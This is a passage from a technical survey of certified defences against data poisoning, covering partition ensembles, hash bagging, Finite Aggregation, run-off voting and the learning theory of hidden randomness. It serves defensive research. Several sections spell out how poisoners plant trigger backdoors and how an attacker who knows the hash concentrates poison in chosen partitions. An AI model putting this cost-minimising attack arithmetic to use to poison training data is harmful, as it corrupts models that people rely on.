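These conditions are harder to meet for graphs because the parts of a graph depend on one another. In a citation network, for example, each node is a paper, each link is a citation, and a classifier predicts each paper's subject. A graph neural network does this by combining a node's features, such as the words in the paper, with those of its neighbours. An attacker might change some of the known subject labels, or add and remove links.

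*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* assumes that the attacker can't alter the node features, and bases its assignment rule on them. To place a label, the defender hashes its node's features. To place a link, the defender joins the features of its two nodes in both orders, hashes each result, and adds the two hashes, so the sum is the same whichever node comes first. The defender then divides the hash or sum by k and takes the remainder.

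No label or link can affect which partition another is assigned to. Flipping a label or adding or deleting a link therefore changes one partition, while rerouting a link can change two. If the attacker can alter both labels and links, the defender splits both and adds up the changes.

The guarantee assumes that node features are trusted, so it doesn't cover changes to them. Altering one node's features could send its label and all its links to new partitions, and every base model also trains on the features directly.

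The rule is sound but, used alone, it produces poor classifiers. Cora-ML, one of the test networks, has 2,810 nodes in seven classes, and the experiments used 843 labels for training. With 80 partitions, each base model gets about ten labels. The ensemble's accuracy was about 40 percent, compared with 78.77 percent for a single graph network trained on all the labels.

Splitting the links works no better. Beyond about 30 partitions, the ensemble was less accurate than an ordinary neural network that ignores links. That network reached 74.02 percent accuracy on Cora-ML, and no attack on the links can affect it, so a defence against link poisoning is only worth having if it does better.

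Self-Training Graph Partition Aggregation (ST-GPA) fills in the missing data. When labels are scarce, each base model first spreads its few known labels along the links to neighbouring nodes. It then trains on the enlarged set and adds its most confident predictions as further labels. When links are scarce, each base model adds new ones between nodes that it confidently predicts are in the same class.

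Each base model makes these additions using only its own partition and the trusted data, so a poisoned label or link can't affect the other models. The best number of extra links varied a lot between datasets, but a defender who tuned it on untrusted data would reintroduce the joint-tuning leak.

ST-GPA typically restored clean accuracy to between 70 and 80 percent and made much larger values of k practical. The link experiments used 800 partitions, each with only about ten of Cora-ML's 7,981 links.

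On a simplified version of Cora-ML with two classes, ST-GPA certified 66.5 percent of the test nodes as correct when the attacker could flip 5 percent of the labels, and 36.2 percent when the attacker could flip 10 percent. LabelCert, a method that calculates exact certificates for idealised networks, certified 68.7 and 32.6 percent. The two methods are hard to rank at 5 percent, because ST-GPA's result there had a standard deviation of 17.8 percentage points. LabelCert is practical only for a few dozen labels, while ST-GPA can handle thousands.

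Small networks have too little data for more than about ten partitions, and the ensemble could certify hardly any of their predictions against even one change when both labels and links could be poisoned. The method also relies on linked nodes usually belonging to the same class. In tests on artificial networks, it began to help when about 60 percent of links joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well when more than 70 percent did.

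### Hash-based random forests

A later change to the data can undo a sound assignment rule. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, applied hashing and voting to random forests, which are themselves collections of decision trees. Their procedure for N forests has three steps:

1. Write out each example's feature values as a single string, hash it with MD5 and use the remainder after division by N to choose one of N partitions.
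2. Deal the examples in each partition out in turn to N training sets, so that every training set gets an equal share of every partition.
3. Train one forest on each training set and let the forests vote.

Anisetti and colleagues added the dealing step, which has no equivalent in DPA, to make the training sets equal in size and similarly varied. But with this step, which training set an example joins depends on its position within its partition.

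Suppose there are three forests, and one partition contains examples a to f in that order. Forest 1 gets a and d, forest 2 gets b and e, and forest 3 gets c and f. If the attacker inserts an example x before a, forest 1 gets x, c and f, forest 2 gets a and d, and forest 3 gets b and e. The examples from the other partitions stay with the same forests as before, so all three forests now train on new combinations of examples. One insertion can therefore change every vote, and DPA's certificate no longer applies.

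The guarantee still applies if the attacker can only flip labels. The hashed string contains the feature values but not the label, so flipping a label leaves every example in place and affects one forest. Changing a feature usually changes the hash, which moves the example to another partition and shifts the examples after it in both partitions.

The experiments measured accuracy under random poisoning by an attacker with little knowledge. Label flipping did by far the most damage, while random changes to features had little effect even on a single forest. The table shows accuracy before and after the attacker flipped 35 percent of the training labels, averaged over five runs.

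| Task | Single forest, clean | Single forest, poisoned | 21 forests, clean | 21 forests, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising musk molecules | 91.87% | 69.46% | 88.18% | 81.36% |
| Detecting Android malware | 98.83% | 76.25% | 97.10% | 96.16% |
| Filtering spam | 94.90% | 77.52% | 90.12% | 90.16% |

The fourth task, detecting eye disease, was harder and had only 864 training examples. With 25 percent of the labels flipped, the accuracy of a single forest fell from 69.91 to 60.65 percent, and that of 21 forests fell from 67.59 to 64.04 percent.

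A likely explanation for the improvement is that random label errors mislead different forests on different inputs, so the vote averages them out. The guarantee that one poisoned example changes at most one vote can't explain it. In the malware experiment, flipping 35 percent of the labels means about 4,060 flips, which gave every forest wrong labels for roughly a third of its data, while a vote among 21 models can never have a certificate above 10. An attacker who chose which labels to flip could try to mislead all the forests in the same direction, and random flips don't test for that.

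Splitting can also reduce accuracy when there is little poison. With 10 percent of the labels flipped, the single spam filter (91.72 percent) was still more accurate than the ensemble of 21 (90.53 percent). An ensemble of three was more accurate than both, at 93.10 percent.

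## Can random or overlapping subsets do better than disjoint ones?

DPA puts each training example in one partition, so adding base models leaves less data for each. Its certificate must also assume that every poisoned example affects a model that votes for the leading class. Random and overlapping subsets can relax both constraints, but one poisoned example may then reach several models, so the defender needs a new way to bound the damage.

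### Bagging with small random subsets

Ordinary bagging can't give a useful certificate because each example is used to train most of the models. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, used much smaller random samples. If each base model trains on 500 random examples out of 50,000, each example appears in about 1 percent of the subsets.

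Their proof concerns an idealised ensemble with a base model for every possible subset. Let n be the number of training examples and s the number of random draws that make up a subset. Suppose the attacker alters r examples. Each draw misses them with probability 1 − r/n, so a whole subset avoids them with probability (1 − r/n)^s. At worst, every model whose subset contains an altered example moves its vote from the leading class to the closest rival, which narrows the gap by twice that model's share of the vote. The prediction therefore stays the same as long as:

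2 × [1 − (1 − r/n)^s] < gap

Here the gap is the difference between the two classes' shares of the vote. Suppose n is 50,000, s is 500 and the vote is 60 percent to 40, a gap of 0.2. If ten examples are altered, 9.5 percent of the subsets contain at least one of them. This narrows the gap by at most 0.19, so the leading class still wins. Eleven could narrow it by 0.208, so the certificate covers only ten altered examples. DPA with 100 partitions also trains each model on 500 examples, but with the same vote it certifies only five altered examples, because each may affect two partitions.

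Bagging also has a large advantage against insertions. In DPA, the attacker can aim every inserted example at a partition whose model votes for the leading class, whereas bagging puts each one in a random selection of subsets, so it takes votes from both classes in proportion to their share. For the same vote of 60 to 40, the insertion formula gives bagging a certificate of 18, compared with 10 for DPA.

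Jia and colleagues proved that nobody can derive a larger certificate from these vote shares without assumptions about how the base models learn. The proof also allows randomness in the training itself, whereas DPA requires that the same data always produce the same model.

### Estimating the vote from a thousand models

The idealised ensemble would need n^s models, which is too many to train. The defender instead trains base models on a limited number of random subsets, 1,000 in most of the experiments, and treats their votes as a sample of the idealised ensemble's votes. From this sample, the defender calculates a lower bound on the leading class's share in the idealised ensemble and an upper bound on the closest rival's, and uses the difference as the gap. The defender also limits the probability that the bounds are wrong, to 0.001 in the experiments. If the lower bound isn't above the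 upper one, the method gives no answer for that input.

This margin of error substantially weakens the certificate. In the example above, suppose there are two classes and 1,000 models vote 600 to 400. With an error probability of 0.001, the defender can only be confident that the leading class's true share is at least about 55 percent, which reduces the certificate from ten altered examples to four. If the defender uses the same models to certify 10,000 test inputs, the error probability has to cover all of them together. The lower bound then falls to between 51 and 52 percent, and the certificate falls to one altered example.

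Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, point out that this works only for a fixed number of test inputs. The chance that at least one certificate is wrong grows as a service answers more queries.

On MNIST, Jia and colleagues used bagging with 1,000 models, each trained on 100 randomly chosen images, and reached a certified accuracy of 91.1 percent against 100 poisoned examples. In tests by Wang and colleagues, DPA with 1,200 partitions reached 92.11 percent at the same budget. On CIFAR-10, they report that DPA certified more than 46 percent of test images at a budget of ten and about 34 percent at a budget of 20, while methods based on random subsets certified less than 40 percent and less than 25 percent, respectively. The comparison is slightly unfair to bagging because it counts an altered example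 as one change, while DPA counts it as two.

Larger subsets make the base models more accurate, but certified accuracy falls faster as the poisoning budget grows because more subsets contain poison. Jia and colleagues used 500 images per subset for most of their CIFAR-10 experiments. A thousand such subsets contain 500,000 images, ten times the size of the training set, whereas DPA puts each image in only one subset.

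### The random draw must come after the attack

A certificate based on random subsets is valid only if the subsets are independent random samples of the training set the defender actually has, including any poison. The attacker must therefore choose the poison without knowing the subsets. The simplest way to ensure this is to draw the subsets after the data are final. Publishing them afterwards doesn't weaken the certificate, because the attacker can no longer change the data. The defender loses the guarantee by publishing a random seed before collecting the data, or by reusing known draws when retraining on new data.

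An attacker who knows the subsets can look for examples that happen to be in many of them. Chen and colleagues measured the possible effect on Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of clothing, using 50 models trained on 1,200 images each. With an attack budget of five, Jia and colleagues' method certified 6,633 of the 10,000 test predictions. When Chen and colleagues instead calculated the worst case for the actual subsets, they could certify none.

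This is because the subsets overlap unevenly. On average, an image is in one subset, but by chance a few are in seven or eight. Five well-chosen images can therefore be in the training data of more than half of the 50 models, which in the worst case is enough to change any prediction. The first figure still holds for an attacker who chooses the poison before the subsets are drawn.

### Hash bagging

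Chen and colleagues proposed hash bagging, which limits how many models each example can affect. The defender uses several hash functions, each of which splits the whole training set into partitions as DPA does. The partitions from all the splits become the training subsets.

Their smallest example has six training examples, and the defender wants three subsets of about three examples each. The first subset contains the examples whose first hash is even, and the second contains the rest. The third subset contains the examples whose second hash is even. Every example is in one of the first two subsets and may also be in the third, so an inserted example reaches at most two models. In general, it reaches at most one model per hash function. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the hash functions.

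Hash bagging lets the defender choose the number of models and the size of their subsets separately. But overlap alone doesn't improve the certificate. Suppose one hash function produces 50 partitions and the vote is 30 to 20. A second function adds another 50 models, and the vote becomes 60 to 40. The gap has doubled, but an inserted example can now change two votes instead of one, so the certificate is still 5.

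Using only part of the second split makes things worse. With 60 models, for instance, an inserted example may change two votes out of 60 rather than one out of 50. In an experiment on Fashion-MNIST with 1 percent of the data in each subset, the number of certified predictions was highest at 100 models, where one hash function uses up the whole training set. It declined slightly when the subsets began to overlap.

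Hash bagging's advantage over ordinary bagging therefore comes from limiting how many models each example can affect. On Fashion-MNIST, with 50 models and a poisoning budget of five, hash bagging certified 9,307 of the 10,000 predictions, while ordinary bagging certified none when the attacker knew the subsets. But the subsets were disjoint with these settings, so hash bagging was the same as DPA.

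### Collective certificates

Hash bagging also makes it easier to calculate collective certificates, which bound how many test predictions one attack can change. For ordinary bagging, the optimisation has to search over every choice of training examples to poison, whereas for hash bagging it only has to search over which models the attacker corrupts, with a limit on the number corrupted for each hash function. On Fashion-MNIST with 50 models, this reduces the number of combinations from 2^60,000 to 2^50.

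In Chen and colleagues' smallest example, three models vote on three inputs, and each model is wrong about a different input. Corrupting any one model can change the predictions for the two inputs it got right, but not for the input it got wrong.

On real data, collective certificates were moderately better than individual ones. With 50 disjoint subsets on CIFAR-10 and a budget of ten, individual certificates covered 47.05 percent of test images. The collective certificate guaranteed that at least 51.13 percent would remain correct. Computing the collective certificate requires no extra training, although Chen and colleagues allowed the solver about two seconds per test input. The certificate also doesn't identify which predictions would survive.

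### Finite Aggregation

Hash bagging's individual certificates assume that every model an example reaches votes for the leading class. Wang and colleagues designed Finite Aggregation so that the defender can check this assumption. In their method, the setting k determines how much data each model gets, and d sets the number of models each example reaches.

1. **Split.** The defender hashes every training example into one of k × d buckets.
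2. **Spread.** A fixed rule sends each bucket to d of the k × d base models. Every model receives d buckets, or about 1/k of the data, the same as in DPA with k partitions.
3. **Vote.** The defender trains the models and takes a plurality vote.

With k = 3 and d = 2, there are six buckets and six models, both numbered 0 to 5. Suppose each bucket goes to the model with the same number and to the next one, except bucket 5, which goes to models 5 and 0. Each model then trains on two buckets, a third of the data.

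Suppose also that models 0 to 4 vote "stop" and model 5 votes "speed limit", so the gap is four votes. One poisoned example may corrupt both models that use its bucket. Each corrupted model narrows the gap by two votes if it had voted "stop", by one if it had voted for a third class, and not at all if it had voted "speed limit".

| Bucket | Models that use it | Largest possible reduction in the gap |
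|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 and 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 and 0 | 2 |

To find the certificate, the defender adds up the largest reductions until their total exceeds the gap. One poisoned example can narrow the gap by four, producing a tie, which "stop" wins if ties go to the leading class. Two examples could narrow it by eight, so the certificate is 1. With more classes, the defender repeats the calculation for each rival and uses the smallest result.

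Overlap doesn't help in this case because the attacker can find a bucket whose two models both vote "stop". Wang and colleagues give an example where it does help. Suppose DPA has six partitions, and three models vote "cat" while the others vote "dog", "deer" and "bird". If one poisoned example turns a "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, the two classes tie at two votes each, and "cat" may lose.

Finite Aggregation with k = 6 and d = 2 has 12 models. If the vote shares are the same, six models vote "cat" and two vote for each of the other animals. Suppose each bucket goes to one model that votes "cat" and one that doesn't. A poisoned example can then remove only one "cat" vote, so even if it adds two "dog" votes, "cat" still wins five to four.

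The certificate therefore improves when models that share a bucket vote differently. Even an attacker who knows the buckets, the models and all the votes can't use one example to corrupt two models that vote "cat" if those models share no bucket.

Wang and colleagues also show that as d grows without limit, Finite Aggregation approaches an ensemble over random subsets in which each example has a 1/k chance of being in any given subset. With a finite d, the method approximates that ensemble deterministically, without sampling error.

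In practice, the certificates grew slightly. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, the new calculation gave a larger certificate than simple vote counting for 38 percent of the test images, by 1.18 on average. On MNIST with k = 1,200 and d = 32, the certificate was larger for 58 percent of the images, by about 18 on average. Clean accuracy hardly changed, but training takes d times as much computation as for DPA, because there are d times as many models, each trained on as much data as a DPA model.

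### Run-Off Election

A plurality vote uses only each model's first choice. Neural networks give every class a score, so a model that votes "bird" also shows whether it prefers "cat" or "dog". Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023), in *Run-Off Election*, use these preferences to hold a second round of voting:

1. Each model votes for its highest-scoring class, and the two classes with the most votes go through to the run-off.
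2. Every model then votes for whichever of these two classes it scores higher, and the ensemble outputs the winner.

Suppose three of seven DPA models vote "cat", two "dog", one "deer" and one "bird". In an ordinary vote, the attacker needs to change only one "cat" vote to "dog" for "dog" to win by three to two. If the "deer" and "bird" models both score "cat" above "dog", "cat" wins a run-off between the two by five to two, and the attacker has to corrupt two models to reverse it.

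A larger majority in the run-off isn't enough for a certificate, because the attacker has two ways to change the result:

- **Eliminate "cat" in the first round.** Two other classes have to overtake it. Moving a vote from "cat" to "dog" narrows the gap with "dog" by two but the gap with "deer" by only one, so the attacker has to divide the poison between them. The defender calculates the cheapest division for each pair of rivals.
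- **Beat "cat" in the run-off.** The attacker has to get a rival into the run-off and then make it win there. "Dog" is already in the run-off. "Deer" would first have to overtake "dog", so the attacker might even take votes away from the runner-up.

A poisoned example can affect both rounds, so for each rival in the second kind of attack, the defender takes the larger of the number needed to reach the run-off and the number needed to win it, rather than adding them. The certificate is one less than the fewest poisoned examples with which either kind of attack can succeed. If ties go to "cat", and nearly all the models score "cat" above "deer" and "bird", the certificate in this example is 1, compared with 0 under an ordinary vote.

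With the same base models and no extra training, adding a run-off to DPA raised certified accuracy by up to 4.73 percentage points on MNIST, 3.14 on CIFAR-10 and 3.18 on GTSRB. The run-off helped most against large poisoning budgets. Clean accuracy fell slightly, and certified accuracy could also fall slightly at small budgets. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that this is because the second round counts the preferences of models that are unreliable on the input.

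### Gains and training costs

Finite Aggregation changes the training subsets and Run-Off Election changes the vote, so a defender can combine them. The table shows certified accuracy from experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Rezaei and colleagues. Both versions of Finite Aggregation use d = 16, so training their base models takes about 16 times as much compute as training DPA's.

| Dataset | k | Poisoning budget | DPA | Finite Aggregation | Finite Aggregation with run-off |
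|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 300 | 77.12% | 78.91% | 80.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 10 | 46.44% | 48.85% | 51.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 20 | 34.01% | 37.56% | 40.71% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 10 | 74.15% | 74.66% | 75.55% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 15 | 30.19% | 33.95% | 35.76% |

On CIFAR-10 with k = 250, training took about 3 hours on one GPU for DPA with a run-off and 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with d = 16. With k = 50, DPA with a run-off certified more images than Finite Aggregation with d = 32 at budgets of 15 and above. A defender who can't do much extra training should therefore try the run-off first.

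Rezaei and colleagues tested another way to use the extra computing power. They trained d models on each DPA partition with different random seeds, averaged their scores and then held a run-off between the partitions. With d = 32 and k = 50 on CIFAR-10, this certified 47.61 percent of images at a budget of 20, compared with 19.93 percent for Finite Aggregation.

This gain of almost 28 percentage points is the largest in their results, but it needs independent confirmation. With d = 16, the same method certified only 27.47 percent. In their other tests, doubling d changed certified accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so a jump of 20 points is hard to explain.

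The four methods make different demands on the defender:

| Method | How it chooses the subsets | How many models one inserted example can reach | Is the certificate deterministic? | Does it need secret randomness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified bagging | Random draws with replacement | Varies by chance, about 1% on average with 500 draws from 50,000 examples | No, it has a small probability of error | Yes, until the training data are final |
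| Hash bagging | Several hash functions, each splitting the whole training set | At most one per hash function | Yes | No |
| Finite Aggregation | A hash function assigns examples to buckets, and a fixed rule sends each bucket to d models | d out of k × d | Yes | No |
| Run-Off Election | The same way as DPA or Finite Aggregation | One with DPA, d with Finite Aggregation | Yes | No |

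## How much does an attacker gain by knowing the assignment?

DPA, hash bagging and Finite Aggregation keep their guarantees even if the attacker knows exactly how the defender splits the data. If the split is secret, a real attack can still need more poisoned examples than the certificate suggests. How many more depends mainly on the dose per partition, which is the number of poisoned examples needed to change one base model's vote.

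### The certificate already assumes full knowledge

Levine and Feizi's theorem covers every poisoned training set within the certified budget, including those that an attacker with full knowledge would build. The certificate is therefore the same whether the assignment rule is public or secret, since an attacker who doesn't know the rule could still produce the worst arrangement by chance.

Gao and colleagues use a keyed hash, but the step that limits the damage works even if the hash isn't secret. If at least a quarter of t base models have enough data to vote, an attacker who corrupts b of them controls at most 4b/t of the votes. For example, an attacker who corrupts five of 400 models controls at most 5 percent of the votes, no matter which five they are.

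The certificate is therefore a lower limit on the cost of an attack, and secrecy can only push the actual cost further above it.

### When one example is enough

The earlier vote of 30 to 20 among 50 partitions can be used to calculate how many more examples an attacker needs without knowing the assignment. There are two classes and ties go to the leader, so the attacker has to change six of the 30 leading votes. The figures here and in the next three subsections are illustrative arithmetic, not experimental results. They assume that the attacker only inserts examples, that every leading model has the same dose, and that an example the attacker can't aim is equally likely to land in any partition.

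Suppose first that the dose is one.

- **The attacker knows the rule, including any key, and the votes.** They put one example in each of six leading partitions, so they need 6.
- **The attacker knows the rule but not the votes.** They put one example in each of several different partitions, but some of those models already vote for the attacker's class. If the attacker works through the 50 partitions in random order, the 30 leading ones divide the other 20 into 31 gaps, with an average of 20/31 partitions in each. To reach the sixth leading partition, the attacker has to get through six gaps. The average cost is 6 + 6 × 20/31, or 6 × 51/31, which is about 9.9 examples.
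- **The attacker knows neither.** Now some examples also land in partitions that the attacker has already poisoned. The first useful hit takes 50/30 examples on average. After that, 29 useful partitions remain, so the second takes 50/29, and so on up to 50/25 for the sixth. The total is 50 × (1/30 + 1/29 + 1/28 + 1/27 + 1/26 + 1/25), or about 11.

An attacker who knows the votes but not the assignment rule also needs about 11, because they know which partitions they want to poison but can't control which ones their data lands in.

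Hiding everything therefore adds only about five examples to the number an attacker needs. It also means the attacker can never be completely sure of success, because they can't choose which partitions their examples land in. Without seeing the votes, they don't know when to stop. An attacker who knows the rule can be sure of winning with 26 examples in 26 different partitions, because only 20 models already vote the attacker's way.

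### When each model needs ten

With a dose of ten, an attacker who knows everything needs six sets of ten examples, or 60 in total. An attacker who knows only the rule still has to try about 9.9 partitions on average, at ten examples each, and so needs about 99.

An attacker who can't choose which partition each poisoned example goes to needs ten to land by chance in each of six leading partitions. If n examples are assigned at random, the number in any one partition approximately follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of n/50.

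With 300 examples, each partition receives an average of 6. The formula gives each partition an 8.4 percent chance of receiving at least ten, so on average only 2.5 of the 30 leading models change their votes. With 360 examples, the average per partition rises to 7.2 and the chance of receiving at least ten rises to 19 percent, so an average of 5.7 models change their votes. The chance that six or more change is then slightly better than even. The average number of examples needed to change six votes is also about 360.

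| Dose per partition | Knows the rule and the votes | Knows only the rule | Can't aim | Can't aim, compared with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9.9 | 11 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 60 | 99 | 360 | 6 times |
| 100 | 600 | 987 | 4,550 | 7.6 times |
| d, very large | 6d | 9.9d | nearly 50d | nearly 8.3 times |

Keeping the assignment secret adds little protection when one poisoned example is enough to change a model's vote, and much more when each model needs many. When the average partition has seven poisoned examples, a few will have ten by luck, but when the average is 70, almost none will have 100. As the number needed to change a vote grows, an attacker who doesn't know the assignment has to fill all 50 partitions almost to that number, even though only six of them matter. Secrecy therefore multiplies the number of poisoned examples needed by a factor that approaches a limit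 of 50/6, or about 8.3.

If an attacker knows the rule, hiding the votes increases protection by a factor of only 1.6 at any dose. At large doses, nearly all of the protection comes from hiding the rule.

Exact copies can undo much of this protection, because plain content hashing sends them all to the same partition. If ten copies do as much damage as ten different examples, the attacker needs about 11 batches of ten copies, or about 110 poisoned examples instead of 360.

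### Close votes and unanimous ones

Keeping the assignment secret helps most for predictions with the smallest certificates. If the vote is 26 to 24, an attacker who knows the assignment needs to corrupt only two models. When corrupting each model takes a very large number of poisoned examples, an attacker who doesn't know the assignment needs nearly 25 times as many in total, because their examples are spread across all 50 partitions.

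If the vote is 50 to 0, both attackers have to corrupt 26 models, more than half of the ensemble. If corrupting each model takes ten poisoned examples, the attacker who knows the assignment needs 260, and the one who doesn't needs about 490, or 1.9 times as many. Knowing the votes makes no difference here, because every model votes for the leader.

A backdoor meant to work on almost any input is closer to the unanimous case, because the attacker has to win votes that the correct class would normally win easily. A secret split therefore protects less against such a backdoor than against an attack on one doubtful prediction.

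### When some models are easier to corrupt

Real base models don't all have the same dose. Suppose ten of the 30 leading models are weak and need only two poisoned examples each, while the other 20 need 14, so the average is still ten. An attacker who knows which models are weak needs only 12 examples, two for each of six weak models. An attacker who knows the rule, the votes and the two possible doses, but not which models are weak, can put two examples in each of 26 leading partitions. This always works because at least six of the 26 models must be weak, but it takes 52 examples.

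Defenders therefore also have reason to hide which models are weak. An attacker who knows this can also quickly work out which attack needs the fewest changes to the training data. For label flips, EnsembleCert, from *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, computes that attack by solving a knapsack problem. For each base model, the attacker can leave the vote alone, move it to the rival class or move it to whichever class takes the fewest flips to reach. The last option narrows the gap by only one vote but may need far fewer flips. The solving time grows only with the square of the number of partitions.

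### Is the dose a number or a share?

Splitting also changes the dose itself, because each base model trains on less data. Suppose a single model trained on all the data needs 500 poisoned examples. There are two simple possibilities for an ensemble of 50:

- **The dose is a fixed share of the training data.** Each base model has a fiftieth of the data and needs ten poisoned examples. For the vote of 30 to 20, the attacker who knows everything needs 60 and the one who can't aim needs about 360. Both attacks are cheaper than attacking the single model.
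- **The dose is a fixed number.** Each base model needs 500, whatever the size of its partition. The attacker who knows everything then needs 3,000 and the one who can't aim needs about 24,000.

In the first case, splitting gives the defender a certificate of 5 but makes a successful attack easier. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, provide evidence on which case is closer to the truth. They trained DPA on 1.28 million small ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, using 3 to 16 partitions. They then added a black square to randomly selected training images and relabeled them as a target class. The table shows how often the model assigned validation images with the same square to that class.

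| Size of the square | Poisoned images | Single model | 4 partitions | 16 partitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels | 32 | 70.27% | 56.86% | 22.51% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 128 | 95.04% | 92.21% | 83.50% |
| 1 pixel | 1,281 | 67.36% | 4.48% | 0.35% |
| 1 pixel | 3,843 | 80.89% | 66.90% | 2.13% |

Random poison makes up about the same share of every partition as of the whole dataset, but splitting the data can still help. In one attack, 3,843 images with a one-pixel trigger fooled the single model most of the time and the 16-partition ensemble almost never. If only the share of poison mattered, each base model would be as badly poisoned as the single model, and voting would hardly help. Wang and Feizi attribute this to "poisoning overfitting", in which a model with only a few poisoned images can memorise them without learning to react to the trigger on new ones.

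The attack's success depends on more than the number of poisoned images per partition. With the large square, 32 images over four partitions and 128 over 16 both average eight per partition, but the attack succeeded 57 percent of the time with four partitions and 84 percent with 16, where each partition had a quarter as much clean data. This comparison is rough because the 16 base models were also narrower networks, but it suggests that smaller partitions take fewer poisoned images to attack, though the number needed falls less than in proportion to partition size.

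However, the ensemble of 16 was too inaccurate to use, classifying 18.29 percent of clean images correctly, compared with 52.53 percent for the single model.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2023) found a similar result with a different kind of attack in *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System*. They attacked ensembles built with SISA, a method that trains models on separate partitions so that a user's data can be deleted without retraining everything. The attacker knew neither the model nor the clean data, and the experiment divided the data at random. As the number of partitions rose from one to nine, the number of poisoned images needed for a similar success rate rose almost linearly. For a backdoor with a visible trigger, it rose from 50 to 400 on MNIST and from 300 to 1,500 on CIFAR-10.

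The number per partition drops from 50 to about 44 on MNIST and from 300 to about 167 on CIFAR-10. The attacker also planted correctly labeled images that hid the backdoor and later asked for their deletion, so these figures don't measure the dose alone. But they too fall between a fixed number and a fixed share.

With very small partitions, the dose needed to change a model's vote can fall to one. In the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison of idealised networks, EnsembleCert's median certificate was 219 label flips with 10 partitions and 173 with 1,000. With 10 partitions, corrupting six models is enough to win the vote, so for the median image, the six easiest to corrupt must need at least 37 flips each on average. With 1,000 partitions, each model had about 50 labels, and the exact calculation certified no more flips than plain vote counting, so a single flip was enough to change each vote that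 mattered. Hiding the assignment would therefore make the attack noticeably harder with 10 partitions, but only slightly harder with 1,000.

The same experiments support the worry that splitting can help a fully informed attacker. In telling the digit 1 from 7, a single idealised network kept a certified accuracy of nearly 80 percent at a number of label flips that reduced the best ensemble's certified accuracy to zero. That ensemble had ten partitions. The result applies to label flips and to a type of network that resists them unusually well, so it doesn't show that a single ordinary network would do better against inserted examples.

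### Putting all the poison in one partition

Knowing the rule also lets an attacker put all the poison in one partition, but in a voting ensemble this is usually a waste. The best attack puts just enough poison in a partition to change its vote, and does this in just enough partitions to change the prediction. In the calculation with a dose of ten, the 60 examples change the prediction if the attacker puts ten in each of six leading partitions. If they all go in one partition, they change only one vote. If they are spread evenly over all 50, they change none, because each model gets only one or two.

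One corrupted vote changes the prediction only if the certificate is zero, for instance in a tie of 25 to 25.

Concentrating poison in one part of the training data becomes dangerous when the model trained on that part decides the output alone. Suppose a company with 50 products trains a separate model on the data for each and sends every question to the matching model. An attacker targeting one product needs to poison only that product's model, because the other 49 don't contribute to the answer. If the system picked one of the 50 models at random for each question, corrupting one would affect about 2 percent of the answers.

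Averaging lies in between. The experiments in *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) put all the poison into one of four partitions and average the four trained models to get the final model. The poisoned model therefore has a weight of a quarter, which reduces its influence but doesn't cap it the way taking the median would.

### Experiments on attackers who know the split

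There seems to be no published experiment that attacks the same hash-based ensemble with the same poisoning budget, once with knowledge of the assignment and once without. Most attack tests use poison that nobody has aimed at particular partitions:

- Wang and Feizi chose the poisoned images at random. They also argue that researchers are too quick to assume that an attacker can easily pick the partition. With 16 partitions and 64 poisoned images, each partition received about four. An attacker who knew the hash could have put about seven in each of nine partitions, enough for a majority if seven is a sufficient dose.
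- Anisetti and colleagues deliberately used MD5 as a worst case because it is outdated. But their poison was also random, so the experiments don't show what an attacker could gain by exploiting the hash.
- *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* includes an attack on ensembles of 20 language models. It altered 10 percent of the whole dataset instead of concentrating on the partitions that would decide the vote.

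These results show how well the ensembles resist an attacker who can't target particular partitions or doesn't try to. They probably overstate the protection against an attacker who can.

The closest direct comparison between an ordinary attacker and an informed one involves a different defence. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) describes an algorithm that groups the training data so that the poison collects in a few groups. The ordinary attacker chose images to poison without regard to the defence. The informed attacker ran the same algorithm on the clean data and then poisoned an equal share of every group to keep the poison from collecting. On CIFAR-10, the defence succeeded in 22 of 24 scenarios against the ordinary attacker and 20 of 24 against the informed one.

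That difference is too small to show much about how useful the knowledge was, and the result may not carry over to hashing. The clustering defence forms its groups from the whole dataset, so adding poison can change them, and the attacker can only predict them in advance. With a known hash, the attacker can compute exactly which partition each poisoned example will enter. The attacker's aim is also reversed, because the clustering defence fails when the poison is spread thinly over every group, whereas an attacker with a large dose against a voting ensemble has to concentrate it in a few chosen partitions.

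## What does learning theory say about hiding the randomness?

A learner can hide its random choices, such as a hash key, from the attacker. In the worst case, hiding them does not allow any guarantee that would otherwise be impossible, because for every learner that relies on secret random choices, there is another that does at least as well when the attacker can see its choices. A different learner is needed because some methods fail completely once their random choices are visible.

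### An attacker who knows the test input

The theory models targeted poisoning in four steps:

1. The attacker picks a data source, meaning a probability distribution over labeled examples.
2. The source produces a training set of n examples and, independently, one test example.
3. The attacker sees all of them, including the correct label of the test example, and replaces up to a share η of the training examples. The poisoning budget is therefore η × n.
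4. The learner trains on the result and classifies the test input.

The learner's error is the probability that it gets the test input wrong.

Learning theory compares a learner with a class of possible classifiers, called hypotheses, such as all straight lines that divide a plane in two. In the realisable setting, one hypothesis in the class classifies everything correctly. The agnostic setting drops this assumption and measures the excess error, which is how much worse the learner does than the best hypothesis in the class.

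The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of points that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane it is 3, because lines can split any three points that aren't all on one line in every possible way, but no set of four.

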